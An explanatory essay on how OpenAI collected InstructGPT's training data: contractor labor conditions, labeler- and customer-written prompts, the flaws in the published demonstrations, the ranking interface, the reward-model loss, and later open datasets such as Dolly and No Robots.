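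The work has also brought risks that InstructGPT labelers hardly faced. OpenAI has asked contractors to upload real work from their jobs and to remove confidential material themselves, with the help of a ChatGPT-based tool. The source is an internal document seen by WIRED and quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. A contractor who misses something confidential could get in trouble with a former employer.

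Contractors can also lose the job for using AI to do it. This happened to several people who reviewed prompts for ChatGPT, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). One Kenyan annotator told Dzieza that ChatGPT let him finish $10 tasks in minutes. In 2021 a labeler would have gained much less by cheating this way, since demonstrations were meant to show GPT-3 something it did not do reliably.

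Data workers often complain of unstable work, even when the hourly rate is good. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI, describes a woman who joined a project through the recruitment company Mercor. She agreed to a background check and monitoring software. She wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging them, work similar to writing demonstrations for InstructGPT. She enjoyed it and thought the pay was good, but nobody told her who the client was. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor canceled it a few days later. This is one pseudonymous account, but Outlier workers also told AlgorithmWatch about long gaps between tasks and clients hidden behind code names. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on data workers in the United States, also describes unpaid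 training and waiting for work.

Unpaid time can make an advertised wage misleading. If a contractor earns *w* an hour for *p* paid hours and spends another *u* hours on unpaid training, the real hourly wage is

$$w_{\text{real}}=w\cdot\frac{p}{p+u}$$

A British Outlier worker interviewed by AlgorithmWatch did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training over three months, which reduced their effective pay from $15 to $11.25 an hour. Another Outlier worker, in the United States, said the true rate was under $5. Former contractors have sued Scale AI in California over unpaid training and overtime. AlgorithmWatch's interviewees are not a random sample, and Outlier did not answer its specific questions.

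Ouyang and colleagues mention a screening test and onboarding for the InstructGPT labelers but do not say whether OpenAI paid for that time. It may not have mattered much to people who stayed on the project, since twelve unpaid hours before 400 paid ones would reduce an hourly rate of $15 only to about $14.56. Steady full-time work may therefore have been worth more to these labelers than a somewhat higher hourly rate, but OpenAI has not published how many of them had such work or for how long.

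## Collecting prompts and writing demonstrations

At the start of the project, OpenAI had few prompts suitable for labelers to write demonstrations for. Customers rarely gave GPT-3 instructions because it did not reliably follow them. They usually wrote the opening of a document for the model to continue. Ouyang and colleagues illustrate how GPT-3 and InstructGPT prompts differ with invented examples modeled on real ones. To get a passage simplified, a GPT-3 user writes that a second grader asked what it means, pastes it in, and ends with a line introducing a plainer version. An InstructGPT user just writes "Summarize this for a second-grade student:" above the text.

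OpenAI wanted to train on direct requests, but customers had little reason to send them until a model could handle them. Labelers therefore wrote the first prompts.

### Prompts that labelers made up

For "plain" prompts, labelers invented any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For "few-shot" prompts, they wrote an instruction and several queries and responses. The instruction might be to give the sentiment of a tweet, with tweets as the queries and "Positive" or "Negative" as the responses. For "user-based" prompts, they wrote prompts to fit what applicants on the API's waitlist had said they wanted to do with it.

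Most labelers never saw the applications. A separate labeler read a list of them and turned them into vague, high-level tasks, leaving out anything specific to one applicant. This hid the applicants' plans from all but one contractor, but it also removed detail that would have made the prompts realistic. A labeler who knows only that somebody wants help with advertising has to invent the product and the audience. User-based prompts were still the only ones in this first batch linked to actual demand, since a few dozen people had to think up the rest.

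OpenAI made several training items out of each few-shot instruction. Suppose a labeler supplied five tweets and their sentiments. One item contains the instruction and four of the tweets with their answers, then asks about the fifth, and the labeler's answer for that tweet serves as the demonstration. The next item asks about a different tweet and uses the other four as examples. An instruction with *K* pairs therefore produces *K* items, each with *K* − 1 worked examples in the prompt. If *F* of *N* labeler-written items came from few-shot instructions with *K* pairs each, the number of separate instructions is

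$$(N-F)+\frac{F}{K}$$

The supervised fine-tuning data contained 11,295 training items written by labelers. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many of these items came from instructions with multiple query-response pairs, or how many pairs such an instruction typically had. If 8,000 items came from instructions with five pairs each, labelers wrote only 4,895 separate instructions. If 10,000 came from instructions with ten pairs each, they wrote only 2,295.

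*F* was probably large. The median labeler-written prompt was 324 tokens long, compared with 67 for customers' prompts in the same data, and worked examples make a prompt long. The researchers attribute the large number of labeler-written items partly to this multiplication. A model learns more from five items about tweets than from one, since each is about a different tweet, but all five are the same kind of task.

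### Prompts from the Playground

Once the first InstructGPT model was in beta, customers supplied most of the new prompts. OpenAI took them only from the Playground, its web page for trying out models, not from customers' finished products. Ouyang and colleagues say this made informed consent easier to get. OpenAI told users that it could train future models on their prompts, through an alert whenever they switched to an InstructGPT model and an announcement in a Slack channel for developers.

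A repeated alert is much harder to miss than a clause in the terms of service. But it only gave notice, and a customer who objected apparently had to avoid the model or keep anything private out of the prompt. Also, only the person typing saw it. The researchers' invented examples include prompts in which users paste in an email they received or a transcript of a customer complaint, and the people who wrote those texts would not have seen the alert.

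OpenAI's two accounts of how it dealt with personal information differ. The paper says that the team filtered out training prompts containing such information. In its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI says that human annotators removed the information from all prompts before adding them to the training set. Filtering loses the whole prompt, while editing keeps the request but requires somebody to read the private details first. The paper's main text also mentions the filter only for training data, although labelers ranked outputs for nearly 18,000 validation prompts as well. (Validation data is data that researchers hold back from training to check a model's progress.)

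To stop a few heavy users from dominating the data, the team limited how many prompts each could contribute. The paper's main text gives the limit as 200 per user ID, but the appendix gives it as roughly 200 per organization. With a per-user limit, a company with ten users could supply 2,000 prompts, about 7.5% of the customer prompts used to train the reward model, while a per-organization limit would keep every company below 1%.

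The team also removed near-duplicates. The version of the paper posted in March 2022 describes looking for prompts that share a long opening, while the appendix to the NeurIPS version describes looking for prompts contained within another prompt. These rules can give very different results. If a shop sent 150 prompts, each with the same page of instructions followed by a different product, the first rule would remove nearly all of them, while the second would keep all 150 because none contains another.

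The two versions also differ on where the prompts came from and when the alert appeared. The March version says the prompts came from customers using an early InstructGPT model in the Playground, who saw the alert when they switched to such a model. The NeurIPS version mentions only "a commercial language model API", and its appendix says the alert appeared every time anyone used the API. Someone who read only this later version could easily conclude that OpenAI was collecting prompts from every customer, including those with finished products. The March version is probably the better guide, because it is more specific and explains why the team left those products out.

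Finally, the researchers divided the prompts by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and validation data. Someone who uses the Playground for real-estate listings may send dozens of similar requests. If some of these were in the training data and others in the validation data, a model could score well by learning that customer's template.

### How much came from each source

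Ouyang and colleagues break down the datasets by who wrote the prompts:

| Dataset | Labelers' prompts | Customers' prompts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning, training | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, validation | 1,550 | 103 | 1,653 |
| Reward model, training | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reward model, validation | 3,488 | 14,399 | 17,887 |
| Reinforcement learning, training | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |
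| Reinforcement learning, validation | 0 | 16,185 | 16,185 |

Labelers wrote 89% of the prompts in the supervised training data but only 20% of those used to train the reward model. GPT-3 therefore learned to imitate answers mostly to requests labelers had invented, and customers' real requests shaped the model mainly through the rankings and reinforcement learning. The NeurIPS version's reference to "a small number of labeler-written prompts" in the data describes the demonstrations poorly, even allowing for the multiplied few-shot items.

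The counts may also be higher than the number of prompts OpenAI trained on. The researchers write that they filtered out prompts longer than 1,000 tokens, but their statistics include prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, so the statistics presumably describe the data before filtering.

The paper does not give the number of customers, but it can be estimated from the average number of prompts each one contributed. For the reward model's training data, that average was 5.35:

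$$\frac{26{,}584}{5.35}\approx 4{,}970$$

About 870 customers supplied the 1,430 prompts that labelers answered for the supervised training data. For the reinforcement learning data, at an average of 6.01 prompts per customer, the figure is about 5,180. Many customers probably appear in both datasets, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

Customers in the reward model's validation data averaged 27.96 prompts each, more than five times the training average, which implies there were only about 515 of them. If each customer could contribute at most 200 prompts, a random division of customers would hardly ever produce such a gap, so the team must have divided them in some other way or applied the limit differently. Checks on the validation data therefore mostly measured how well a model served heavy users. The separate test set was much broader, with 3,196 prompts from roughly 1,770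 customers.

All these customers had access to the API when OpenAI was mostly admitting people from a waitlist, so even 5,000 of them were not representative of the public.

### What customers asked for

Labelers sorted the prompts into ten use cases. The shares below are for customers' prompts in the reward model's dataset, and the median lengths come from a similar set of about 48,000 prompts. The examples paraphrase ones the researchers made up to resemble real requests.

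| Use case | Share | Median length (tokens) | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation | 45.6% | 52 | Write a story about a bear who befriends a seal |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | 18 | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | 36 | Suggest ten science fiction books |
| Chat | 8.4% | 240 | Reply as a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | 99 | Make a formal text more light-hearted |
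| Summarization | 4.2% | 284 | Summarize a conversation, including any complaints |
| Classification | 3.5% | 124 | Rate a text's sarcasm from 1 to 10 |
| Other | 3.5% | 72 | "start with where" |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | 166 | Give the moral of a supplied story |
| Extraction | 1.9% | 149 | List the place names in an article |

"Open" questions rely on what the model learned in training, while "closed" ones usually come with a text that contains the answer. The boundaries between categories are loose. The researchers' examples put translation under rewriting, and a multiple-choice question about the shape of the earth under closed question answering, though it comes with no text. Generation is a broad category that covers both rap lyrics and email replies, so the shares show that customers mostly wanted new text but give much less detail about what kind.

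Labelers also marked other features of the prompts. About 26% of the reward model's training prompts set an explicit constraint unrelated to safety, such as a length limit. Another 19% were "closed domain", meaning the answer should use only information in the prompt. Almost 16% were written as text to continue, the older way of prompting. Labelers considered 8% ambiguous. The list of features changed during the project, so not every prompt was checked for all of them.

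Labelers marked 0.9% of the prompts with demonstrations as sensitive, compared with 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts. If the 0.9% rate held across all the supervised data, the whole team wrote about 115 demonstrations for sensitive prompts, or around three per labeler. The screening test had included writing such demonstrations, so OpenAI may have expected more sensitive prompts. But labelers inventing tasks for an employer are unlikely to volunteer many upsetting ones.

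A model can handle a type of prompt poorly if its training data contained few examples. When the researchers asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model accepts false premises like this because few training prompts contained them. This is plausible, since labelers inventing useful tasks would seldom think of a misleading question. But the model also struggled with prompts that combined several constraints, even though constraints were common in the training data, so adding more prompts of a given type would not necessarily have fixed every weakness.

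Almost all the data was in English. An automatic language detector classified about 96% of some 110,000 items as English, but the researchers estimate that the true share may be 99% or more because the detector makes mistakes. They list 36 other languages that it found, including Spanish and Tibetan. Tagalog and Bengali are not on the list, although Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the two largest nationalities in the labeler survey.

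InstructGPT could follow some instructions in other languages, but it often answered in English. When asked in Swedish for a story about a time-traveling frog, it wrote one in English that twice used the Swedish word "groda" for the frog.

### How labelers wrote demonstrations

A labeler first had to work out what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. Some prompts stated the task directly, such as asking for a story about a wise frog. Others only implied it, by giving two frog stories and leaving room for a third, or by giving the opening of a story to continue. The labeler then wrote an answer, following OpenAI's written instructions and using their own judgment where the instructions were not enough. They were also supposed to consider what the user presumably wanted but had not asked for, such as a truthful answer.

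OpenAI told labelers to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. This kept them from guessing and giving the model a bad example by confidently answering the wrong question. But customers would keep sending unclear prompts, and a good reply is often to ask what the person means. Skipping these prompts gave the model fewer chances to learn to do that. Ambiguous prompts still made up about 5% of the supervised training data.

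The demonstrations were short. Half of those for labeler-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, and half of those for customers' prompts had 39 or fewer:

| Source of prompt | Number of demonstrations | Median prompt | Median demonstration | Mean demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelers | 12,845 | 324 tokens | 18 tokens | 38 tokens |
| Customers | 1,533 | 67 tokens | 39 tokens | 88 tokens |

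These figures combine the training and validation data. Few-shot items probably explain much of the difference, because the answer to a tweet-sentiment question can be a single word. A few demonstrations were far longer than the median, which is why the means are so much higher. At least one demonstration for a customer's prompt was empty.

The demonstrations total about 620,000 tokens, calculated by multiplying the number from each source by their mean length. GPT-3's original training used nearly half a million times as much text. Responses to customers' prompts make up about a fifth of the demonstration text, twice their share of the demonstrations by number, so the model had somewhat more practice at answering real requests than one would expect from the prompt counts.

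The SFT model that OpenAI used as a baseline went through this small set of demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting validation demonstrations word for word, which is normally a sign that a model is memorizing its training data. But its outputs kept improving, according to both the reward model and human raters. A story can be good without resembling the one a labeler wrote, so predicting the labeler's exact words was a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted. Reinforcement learning started from a different model, which had gone through the demonstrations only twice, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in.

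### Five published examples

OpenAI did not release the dataset, but Ouyang and colleagues print five labeler-written prompts with their demonstrations, chosen from a group of 15 to show a range of tasks. The demonstrations are useful but have considerable flaws.

One prompt contains a news report on unemployment in September 2020 and instructions to list one positive and one negative trend as bullet points, with rules about dashes, capital letters and periods. The labeler followed every rule. For the positive trend, the labeler wrote that the jobless rate had fallen from 15% to 8.4%, though the starting rate in the report was "near 15%". For the negative trend, the labeler wrote that jobless claims had risen from 860,000 to 870,000. The earlier figure in the report was 866,000, so the rise was 4,000, not 10,000.

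InstructGPT's response to this prompt contains no figures, so it has no wrong ones. It is still worse than the labeler's because it suggests that recent job gains were larger than in previous months, whereas according to the report they had slowed. GPT-3 continued the article instead of following the request, and added a quotation from an economist who does not appear in the report.

In another example, the labeler answered three questions about an article on the death of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. The first two answers are correct, and the second quotes Ginsburg's last statement exactly. In the third, the labeler misspelled "Bader" and wrongly attributed the chief justice's loss of the deciding vote to the court's upcoming term. The article says that a new term was about to open, but the balance of votes changed because of Ginsburg's death.

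The third example asks what causes an "anxiety lump" in the chest. The prompt begins with "ELI5", internet shorthand for "explain like I'm five", but the labeler's answer mentions the glottis, the vagus nerve and cortisol. It also credits the vagus nerve with speeding up the heart and stopping digestion. In fact the vagus nerve slows the heart and promotes digestion, and other nerves produce the effects that the labeler describes. (The stray umlauts in the printed answer look like a typesetting fault affecting quotation marks, and are probably not the labeler's.)

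The other two demonstrations are better. One uses "serendipity" correctly in a sentence, which was all the prompt asked for. InstructGPT added a definition the user had already supplied. The other turns a stuffed zucchini recipe into a shopping list with all nine ingredients, although the first is spelled "ucchini", which may again be a typesetting error. InstructGPT's version opens with a baking instruction and makes up quantities for several ingredients.

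Three of the five demonstrations therefore contain an error of fact or logic. If only one demonstration in ten had one, five chosen at random would include three or more less than 1% of the time. The overall rate was probably lower than three in five, though, because some of these answers are much longer than the median, and longer answers leave more room for mistakes. The researchers also chose these examples for variety and may not have checked them closely.

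### What a model learns from a mistake

Supervised fine-tuning has no separate measure of accuracy. For a prompt *x* and a demonstration made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces the quantity

$$L=-\sum_{t}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the labeler's next token. In the jobless-claims answer, training makes 860,000 more probable in exactly the same way that it makes the correct 870,000 more probable.

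One slip like this probably does little harm. Suppose labelers miscopied one number in 50, at random. A model that imitated them as closely as possible would give 98% of its probability to the correct number and spread the other 2% over various wrong ones. If it always picked the most probable token, it would copy every number correctly. But the researchers produced their published InstructGPT examples by drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. A model used this way would make errors at the same rate as the labelers.

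Habits that many labelers share are more serious because they don't cancel out. If labelers regularly drop a qualifier such as "near", the model's most probable answer will drop it too. The anxiety answer suggests a worse habit, which is giving a confident technical explanation without knowing whether it is right. A model can learn the confident tone, but not the physiology, from a few hundred examples. GPT-3's original training data might contain the correct facts, but the demonstration pushes the model toward the wrong ones.

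The later steps could correct some of these errors. Labelers can fairly easily check a number against a passage, and ranking a miscopied figure below a correct one trains the reward model to score accurate copying higher. An error about the vagus nerve is more likely to go uncorrected, since a labeler who doesn't know enough to avoid writing it may not recognize it in a model's output either.

In four of the five published examples, InstructGPT's answer is longer than the labeler's, usually without being more useful. The model's wordiness therefore more likely came from GPT-3 itself or from the rankings than from imitating the labelers' demonstrations.

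### Customer data after InstructGPT

OpenAI later announced in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* that it would no longer train on data sent through its API unless the customer opted in, and presented the change as a response to feedback from developers. OpenAI's *Your data* dates the change to 1 March 2023. Data from before then could still have gone into training if the customer had not opted out, as Gizmodo (2023) reported at the time.

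OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, keeps this rule for the API and the business versions of ChatGPT. API customers can still choose to share data, for example by giving feedback in the Playground. OpenAI may train on individual ChatGPT users' conversations unless they opt out. A company testing prompts in the Playground now has stronger protection than it had in 2021. OpenAI also now has far more requests from the general public than the roughly 5,000 customers behind InstructGPT could provide.

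### Datasets modeled on InstructGPT's

Because OpenAI kept its demonstrations private, others who wanted similar data had to collect their own. In March and April 2023, the software company Databricks asked its employees to write prompts and answers for its model Dolly 2.0. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, said the purpose was "trying to show the model how to behave", according to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). The employees produced more than 15,000 examples that anyone could use, even commercially. Willison notes in *Free Dolly* that other recent models of this kind had relied on data derived from GPT-3.

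Databricks gave its employees eight categories, seven from the ten in the InstructGPT paper and one for anything else they wanted to write. Going by the list in the dataset catalog of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, Databricks left out chat, rewriting and "other". The training data for Databricks's model, Dolly, therefore omitted chat and rewriting, which together made up 15% of the prompts that InstructGPT's customers sent.

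Databricks got ideas from many more people than OpenAI did, though all of them worked for one software company. Willison puts the number of contributors at 5,000, or an average of three examples each. OpenAI's labelers would each have written about 360 demonstrations if they had shared the work equally, so they had much more practice, and they could also ask the researchers for advice. Neither approach prevented mistakes, and Databricks warns that its data may contain typos and factual errors. Like OpenAI's first labelers, Databricks employees made up requests instead of answering customers' real ones.

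A second open dataset, No Robots, is closer to the original in how it was made. It contains 10,000 prompts and demonstrations by skilled annotators, with 500 set aside for testing. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* describes the dataset as modeled on InstructGPT's and advertises that GPT models did not generate the examples. This had become a selling point because having a model write the answers was much cheaper by then.

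People still write demonstrations, as the Mercor contractor did, but recipes such as Tülu 3 start mostly from machine-written ones. Existing models can now answer ordinary requests competently, an option OpenAI did not have when it asked its labelers for shopping lists. Human writers are worth paying mainly where models still fall short, which fits OpenAI's recent recruitment of bankers and other professionals for tasks from their own work.

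## Ranking four to nine outputs and rating each one

For most prompts, labelers scored each of four to nine model outputs and then ranked them all, rather than writing a demonstration. The reward model in the paper learned only from the rankings. OpenAI later trained some of its released models on the outputs that labelers had scored highest.

### A task on the labeling screen

Labelers and researchers used the same web page, and Ouyang and colleagues print two screenshots of it. The first shows a single output beside its prompt, a request to summarize a news article. The labeler scores the output using buttons from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), answers a column of yes/no questions, and goes on to the next output. The page also has a skip button, but labelers sometimes used a translation service for simple prompts in languages they didn't speak.

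A timer at the top reads 5 minutes 39 seconds. The prompt contains the placeholder "{article}" where the article should be, so this was probably not a real task, and the timer probably doesn't show the pace of the work.

The second screenshot shows the ranking page, with columns running from "Rank 1 (best)" to "Rank 5 (worst)". Someone has placed three of five short texts about parrot research in the columns, and the other two are still in a box above. OpenAI encouraged ties when two outputs seemed about equally good. It also gave labelers written instructions on what to weigh when deciding which output was better.

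Before ranking the outputs, labelers checked each one for faults. This probably made the rankings more careful than a quick choice between two texts would have been. It may also have influenced the rankings, since a labeler who has just answered a question about moral judgments is more likely to notice a moral judgment in the text. Ouyang and colleagues say the effect of interface design on the data needs more study.

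The screenshot shows eight yes/no questions and an overall rating for each output, so a labeler with nine outputs had to make 81 entries before starting to rank them.

### What the questions asked

The paper lists 11 yes/no questions in addition to the quality score. Together they make up the metadata ratings:

| Does the output... | In the screenshot? | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
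| Fail to follow the correct instruction or task | Yes | Less often |
| Seem inappropriate for a customer assistant | Yes | Less often |
| Make up information ("hallucination") | No | 21% against 41% |
| Satisfy a constraint in the instruction | No | More often |
| Contain sexual content | Yes | Too rare to tell |
| Contain violent content | Yes | Too rare to tell |
| Encourage, or fail to discourage, violence or self-harm | Yes | Too rare to tell |
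| Denigrate a protected class | Yes | Too rare to tell |
| Give harmful advice | Yes | Too rare to tell |
| Express an opinion | No | Too rare to tell |
| Express a moral judgment | Yes | Too rare to tell |

The hallucination figures cover only closed-domain prompts. Summarizing an article is a closed-domain task, so it is odd that the question is missing from the screenshot. The most likely reason is that the list of questions changed during the project.

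OpenAI stopped asking labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful" because they had to speculate too much about how somebody would use the text. An insulting paragraph could do harm in a chatbot but be useful to a developer who needs examples for training a toxicity detector, and labelers could tell little about the eventual product from prompts typed into the Playground. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones.

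Some of the replacement questions ask what is in the text, which a labeler can see. The customer-assistant question still requires labelers to imagine a setting, but they now all imagine roughly the same one. That should make their answers more consistent but somewhat less relevant. A gruesome paragraph that is inappropriate for a customer assistant may suit a horror story, and nearly half of customers' prompts asked for generated text.

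Ouyang and colleagues used the metadata to evaluate finished models and do not report using it to train the reward model. The reward model could learn to give a lower score to an output that denigrated a group only if the labeler also ranked that output lower. The researchers also used the quality scores to compare models. On these scores, GPT-3 fine-tuned on the public FLAN and T0 collections did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt.

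The ratings for rare categories are weaker evidence about safety than they may seem. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that sexual or violent content, denigration and encouragement of abuse were "equally low" for both models. Suppose GPT-3 denigrated a protected class in 1% of outputs and InstructGPT in 0.5%. The researchers would need about 4,700 outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 41% to 21% would take only about 80 from each. The team had so little metadata that it pooled models of different sizes, so it could easily have missed a rare fault becoming half as common.

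### From a ranking to comparisons

A ranking of *K* outputs contains one comparison for every pair:

$$\binom{K}{2}=\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Ranking four outputs gives 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The reward model's 33,207 training prompts therefore produced between 199,242 comparisons (if every ranking had four outputs) and 1,195,452 (if every ranking had nine). Ouyang and colleagues don't publish the actual number, but they say it was an order of magnitude larger than the number of prompts. That would fit a typical ranking of about five outputs, which gives 10 pairs.

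OpenAI dropped tied pairs, so ties reduce the number of comparisons a ranking produces. Suppose a labeler ranks output A first, ties B and C, and puts D fourth and E last. Five outputs make ten pairs, and removing the pair of B and C leaves nine. B and C still influence the reward model through their comparisons with A, D and E, which push both of their scores below A's and above D's and E's.

Labelers did not have to make every comparison separately. Someone who prefers A to B and B to D need not compare A with D. The last column below gives the most head-to-head comparisons that an ideal sorting method ever needs when there are no ties:

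| Outputs ranked | Pairs | Comparisons needed to sort them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 6 | 15 | 10 |
| 7 | 21 | 13 |
| 8 | 28 | 16 |
| 9 | 36 | 19 |

With nine outputs, the order of at least 17 of the 36 pairs can be deduced from the others, so those pairs require no extra work from the labeler but add no new judgment.

### How the reward model learns from a pair

The loss is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For one prompt with *K* ranked outputs, the reward model's loss is

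$$\ell(x)=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{\text{pairs}}-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* is the output the labeler preferred and *y_l* is the other. The reward model gives each output a score *r*. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) converts the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that a labeler would prefer *y_w*. The negative logarithm makes the loss small when this probability is near 1 and large when it is near 0. The sum runs over all pairs in the ranking, and training minimizes the average of ℓ(*x*) over prompts.

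The fraction at the front divides by the number of pairs, which stops prompts with many outputs from dominating. Ouyang and colleagues put this fraction outside a single average over all comparisons, but *K* varies between prompts, so they presumably meant to divide separately for each prompt, as above. A comparison from a ranking of nine outputs then counts a sixth as much as one from a ranking of four.

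If the reward model scores output A one point above output B, it predicts that a labeler will prefer A with probability σ(1), or about 73%. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeler preferred A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeler preferred B. Training adjusts the parameters to widen the gap between the scores when the prediction was right and to narrow or reverse it when the prediction was wrong. The gradient on that gap is nearly three times as large after a wrong prediction.

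A reward gap between two outputs that overstates how much labelers agree increases the loss. If 73% of labelers would choose A, a gap of 1, which predicts A 73% of the time, gives an average loss of about 0.58, while a gap of 3, which predicts A 95% of the time, gives about 0.86. The gap that minimizes the loss therefore depends on how divided labelers are, as well as which output most of them prefer.

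The loss depends only on differences between the reward model's scores for the same prompt, so adding five points to all of them would not change it. It also does not account for how strongly a labeler preferred one output to another. A labeler who rated output A 7 and output B 2 would contribute the same comparison as one who rated them 5 and 4.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the earlier OpenAI project that InstructGPT's reward model extends, used the same type of loss with two outputs at a time. Labelers preferred the longer of two summaries 56.9 ± 0.6% of the time, while the larger of the project's two reward models gave the longer one a higher score 60.3 ± 1.1% of the time, so it favored length slightly more than the labelers did. If InstructGPT's reward model did the same, that would help explain why four of the five published InstructGPT answers are longer than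 the labelers' demonstrations.

### Why OpenAI kept a prompt's pairs together

When the researchers simply shuffled all these comparisons into one list for training, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. It fit the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones.

The cause is repetition, since each output in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. If those pairs are scattered through the list, the program adjusts the model up to eight times on the same text, almost as if it had gone through the data eight times. The model can then lower its loss by memorizing that this story about a frog scores well, without learning what makes a story good. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model was very sensitive to such repetition, and a few passes over the data visibly worsened its validation results.

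They solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single item. The model scored each of the nine outputs once, the program computed the loss for all 36 pairs from those scores, and the results went into one adjustment. Each adjustment used a batch of 64 prompts, and therefore up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons. One pass through the 33,207 prompts took about 520 adjustments.

This also reduced computation, because the model processed nine outputs instead of 36 pairs. The researchers report "much improved" accuracy and loss on validation data but give no figures for the shuffled version, so readers can't tell how much accuracy and loss improved.

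The reward model had 6 billion parameters, far fewer than the 175 billion of the largest InstructGPT model. A 175B reward model was sometimes unstable in training and would have made reinforcement learning take much more compute. The paper is inconsistent about where the 6B model came from. In the main text, the reward model starts from the SFT model, but in the appendix it starts from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets, "mostly for historical reasons". The difference probably matters little, because the team got similar results from either starting point.

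### Ranking many outputs or judging two

OpenAI had labelers rank more outputs at once to collect comparisons faster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that ordering five responses takes less time than judging all ten pairs separately, which is surely right because the labeler reads the prompt and each response only once. Ranking more outputs also reduces the metadata labelers must enter per comparison. On the screen shown in the screenshot, two outputs require 18 entries and yield one pair, while nine require 81 entries and yield 36 pairs.

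But nobody would have to judge all ten pairs of the same five outputs. The labeler could spend the time on pairs from other prompts, and those comparisons would be more independent. A labeler who misunderstands one prompt can spoil all 36 of its pairs. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the cost. If *m* judgments have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

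$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 10 pairs from five outputs are worth about 5.3 independent comparisons and the 36 from nine outputs are worth 8. Judging two outputs yields half a comparison per output read, ranking five yields 1.05, and ranking nine yields 0.89. With ρ = 0.3, ranking five yields 0.54 and ranking nine only 0.35, which is worse than judging pairs. The formula is for averages, not for training neural networks, and nobody has published the correlation in OpenAI's data. Still, it suggests that the lower end of OpenAI's range was the better bargain.

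Long rankings are also hard for people to produce. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) cites advice to ask people for preferences over no more than seven options, because human working memory is limited. OpenAI's labelers ranked up to nine. They had already scored each output, which must have helped, since they could group the outputs by score and then order each group. The middle of a ranking of nine is still likely to be less reliable than its ends.

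Zhu and colleagues also ask whether splitting a ranking into pairs wastes information. The alternative they study is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best of all *K* outputs, then the best of those remaining, and so on. The probability of the whole ranking is

$$P(\text{ranking})=\prod_{i=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{r_j}}$$

where *r*₁ is the score of the output in first place, *r*₂ that of the output in second place, and so on. With two outputs, this reduces to the logistic formula that OpenAI used.

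Suppose three outputs, A, B and C, have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a labeler picks A first with probability 0.67 and then B over C with probability 0.73, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.49. OpenAI's method treats the comparisons A–B, B–C and A–C as independent. With these scores, it would give a combined probability of about 13% to loops, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, although a labeler filling in a ranking cannot produce one.

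Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge on the right scores as data accumulates, but that with enough data, fitting the whole ranking gives more precise estimates. In their simulations, which used between 10 and 500 rankings, the advantage was larger for nine outputs than for four. These results assume that labelers choose as the Plackett–Luce model describes and that the true score is a weighted sum of known features. InstructGPT's reward model learned its own features, and its labelers could declare ties, so it is unknown how much precision OpenAI lost by splitting rankings. The proof does show that splitting them was a reasonable method, though probably not the most efficient one.

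In a more worrying result from the same paper, Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which always choosing the one with the highest fitted score does badly on average, however many comparisons there are. This happens because an answer that rarely appears in the data can get too high a score by chance. They recommend lowering the scores of answers that the data covers poorly, and they see the penalty in InstructGPT's third step for moving away from the SFT model as a rough way of doing so.

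Researchers were still comparing the two methods in 2026. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) compares them for reward models that judge images. An AI model ranks three to five images, and the researchers train on the same rankings twice, once with Plackett–Luce and once after splitting them into pairs. This isolates the effect of splitting, but an AI judge does not get tired by the ninth output, so the design cannot show whether people should rank that many.

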